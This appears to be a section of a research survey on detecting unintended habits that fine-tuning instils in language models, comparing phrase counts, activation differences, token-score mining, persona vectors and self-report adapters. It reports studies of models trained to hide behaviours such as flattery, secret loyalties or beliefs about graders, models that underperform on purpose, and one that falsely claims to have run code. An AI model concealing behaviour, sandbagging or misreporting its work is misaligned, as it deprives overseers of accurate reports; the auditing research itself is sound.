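Counting phrases is the easiest way to look for habits without knowing in advance what they are. A program lists every phrase of one to five words in the training answers and in both models' answers to the same prompts, then ranks the phrases by how much more often the new model uses them than the old one. In an invented example, "I hope this helps" appears in 2 of the old model's 1,000 answers and 30 of the new model's. If 4% of the training answers contain the phrase, the data are the likely source. If almost none do, the developer should look at other stages of training, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to a reward.

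Counting phrases works well for finding verbal tics, even mild ones, but not for finding habits with no fixed wording, such as unwarranted certainty. The number of false alarms depends on the significance threshold. A program that compares 50,000 phrases at the 5% level could flag 2,500 by chance, so correcting for multiple comparisons matters most here.

A language model can search for looser patterns. In the method Kempf and colleagues tested, one model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and a model summarises each group as a claim such as "the new model gives shorter answers". A judge then checks every claim on the 500 fresh prompts. It records how often the behaviour appears in either answer and how often the model named in the claim is the one that shows it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

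One test of this search used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. The search produced a claim describing the harmful advice. That claim was right about which model was which every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the pairs, or about 17 of 500. The search also found that the average answer had shrunk from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, a change nobody had set out to teach.

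In the Gemma model, the search missed the hidden assumption but found that the model's answers were shorter, less detailed and contained more factual errors. The claim about errors applied to 26.5% of pairs and correctly identified the model in 72.0% of those.

These side effects are the best evidence here that a detection method can find accidental habits, and reading answers side by side was enough to find them. But the changes were large, and Kempf and colleagues warn that judges can be unreliable and that the method can't show which differences it missed. The method also gives no overall false-alarm rate, although the check on fresh prompts should remove many false claims. It is probably the first open-ended method to try for detecting padding or excessive certainty in ordinary answers.

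A developer can also ask a model to predict the habits from the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt for an auditing model, which reads a dataset and predicts how training on it would change a model's behaviour on unrelated requests. The predictions should be specific enough to test and should cover style, vocabulary, default formats and persona. The developer can get them without a training run and add the plausible ones to the list of things to count.

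### Activation differences

Some methods look inside the two models and so don't depend on a habit appearing in their answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old model's internal values (its activations) at a middle layer from the new model's and averaged the result:

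$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{old}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Here h is the list of internal values for text i at position j. One method translates this average into the tokens it most resembles. Another, called steering, adds an enlarged copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's internal values as it writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words like "culinary", and steering made the model bring cakes into unrelated answers.

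They then gave these results to GPT-5, acting as an investigator, and let it ask the models up to five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 30 of 33 fine-tuned models (91%). An investigator without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the shared direction was a form of overfitting, so they replaced the fine-tuned model's values along it with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose for all three models, and loss on ordinary web text fell for two of them. Fine-tuning had apparently lowered the training loss by biasing the models toward the subject of the training data, whatever text they were given.

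For chat data, however, the method looks weak. All 33 models had trained on narrow material, such as documents about one set of false facts. When Minder and colleagues tried the method on broad, chat-style fine-tuning, it found minimal traces or none. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the signal considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no investigator reliably identified more than the broad topic. Minder and colleagues also don't report how often the investigator would claim to find a special aim in a model that has none. A related method for models with different designs has similar limits, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents it as a first step that other tests must confirm.

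### Changes in token scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, addressed the weakness with mixed data by comparing the models' scores for every possible next token. A habit can raise a token's probability tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and still hardly ever appear in an answer. Their method works like a phrase count on these hidden changes:

1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
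2. At each position, the program lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most.
3. It counts how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and reports the most frequent ones.

If the changes were random, each token in a vocabulary of 128,000 would appear in about 23 lists, so one that appears in thousands stands out. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data.

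Kocher and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI graders prefer and to hide them. The reported tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that graders favour recipes with chocolate. With so many beliefs, some matches could be coincidence, and the paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for a model without special training. An auditor also couldn't tell from the word "chocolate" alone what the model does with chocolate.

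The method seems able to pick up accidental formatting habits. In a model trained on documents about baking and code, a variant that groups related tokens found a cluster made almost entirely of capital letters. The cluster came from the headings in the training documents, a style nobody had meant to teach. The method might still miss a habit of adding closing summaries, because the first 30 tokens of a web page leave little room for a summary. The choice of reference text matters. For example, Spanish text revealed a belief about Spanish answers that English text had not. A developer looking for chat habits could therefore use whole conversations as the reference text, though Kocher and colleagues tested this only for other kinds of habit.

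### Screening the data with persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To make one, a researcher runs the model on prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the second average from the first.

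The developer can then use the same direction to screen a dataset before any training. They run each example through the original model, record the model's internal values as a vector h, and compute h · d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1. This measures how far h lies along the direction, and the dataset's score is the average over its examples. A dataset that scores much higher than a comparable one may push the model towards the trait, but a score means little without such a comparison.

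*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied this to two kinds of training text, "instructed-false" and "immersive-false", which teach the same false facts in different ways. The researchers scored both on eight directions in Qwen3.6-27B. All eight separated held-out examples of their traits perfectly, but only the sycophancy direction clearly distinguished the two kinds of text for every fact. The two kinds scored almost the same on overconfidence, the trait closest to the habits discussed here.

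This comparison covers only two kinds of text, so it doesn't give a success rate or false-alarm rate for finding bad data. It does show that a direction can detect a trait in clear examples and still be of little use for assessing a real dataset. *Knowingly Wrong* also points out that the screen covers only traits the developer chose in advance, so it can't flag an unexpected fault.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses directions of this kind during training. It builds seven, for traits including confidence and sycophancy, each from five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. It then measures the model's position along each direction at every checkpoint. A developer could plot these positions next to the loss and test a checkpoint's answers when one of them moves sharply. For verbosity, counting tokens is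 easier and more reliable.

### Models that report their own habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what fine-tuning had taught them. They made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different known behaviour, and trained one small set of LoRA parameters, the adapter, that made every copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to fine-tuned models not used in its training and asked those models general questions about unusual behaviour.

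Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter mainly on 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and has learned not to admit it. An investigating model talks to the target and makes ten guesses, succeeding if any is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool they compared. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, which has another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The success rate with ordinary chat alone was 35.5%.

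False alarms are a serious problem for the adapter. In one test on two models that were deliberately underperforming, the adapter reported this in 33.0% of its responses. It made similar claims in 15.8% of its responses about models that were not. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, fewer than one in five such claims would be correct.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) introduces SAR, a method that trains a separate adapter for each model. SAR takes up to 500 training prompts and as many ordinary ones, and finds the direction in the model's activations that separates the two sets. It then trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" Another part of the loss keeps the model from acting out the habit instead of describing it.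 For example, a model that sometimes switches to French should report this, not reply in French.

The test covered eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, with 100 questions each and five answers per question. A question counted as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. SAR's average hit rate was 0.66, against 0.39 for the introspection adapter. This is a generous measure, because answers that are each right only 20% of the time would produce a hit for 67% of questions. In 29% of its answers, SAR described a behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter.

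One of the eight models is especially relevant to mild habits because Kutsyk and Zieliński trained it on 3,300 ordinary instructions with human-written answers and no planted behaviour. They expected it to report only one trait, a tendency to give very thorough answers. The model reported this trait for 55% of questions without any adapter, 72% with SAR, and 36% with the introspection adapter, which mostly led it to report other quirks it did not have. The result is encouraging for SAR, but it is weak evidence that the report reflects the training, because many chatbots would describe themselves as thorough if asked.

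The reports often describe the right behaviour but give a made-up prompt as its trigger, so the developer still needs a grid to find out when the habit appears. For the models whose training had spread to broader behaviour, a judge model sorted correct reports into broad and narrow, but human raters agreed with only about 30% of its "broad" labels.

The AuditBench results give some idea of how much such tools would help with chat data. Sheshadri and colleagues planted half of the behaviours with documents that described them and half with example conversations, which are much closer to ordinary SFT data. The models trained on conversations were harder to investigate. On those with the milder training against confession, tools that read internal values made almost no difference to the success rate, which stayed at about 34%. But the investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion just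 by chatting, because they appeared in the models' ordinary answers. An accidental habit has not been trained to stay hidden, so one that affects everyday answers should also be visible to anyone who compares enough answers.

### When the habit is known but its trigger is not

A developer may suspect that a model has a bad habit, perhaps from a user's complaint, but be unable to find a prompt that reproduces it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for this by briefly training the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a small fraction of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should need less training to show it openly. They divide the behaviour's score after this training by its score after training without the parameter limit, and compare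 this ratio with the ratio for another model or another behaviour.

They tried this on two habits that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, but it never did so on their test prompts. After training with 5% of the adapter's parameters, it reached 0.64 of the full score for this behaviour, and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Gemma 3 27B, which can express distress in long conversations, learned to do so more readily than two other models.

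This is one of the few methods with evidence from natural habits, but Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses a real habit. The fraction of parameters trained also has to be right, because if it is too small the model learns nothing, and if it is too large the comparison models learn the behaviour as well. This could be a particular problem for mild chat habits. Almost any chat model can learn to add a closing summary from a few examples, so the models from before and after fine-tuning might learn it equally fast, even if only one of them has the habit.
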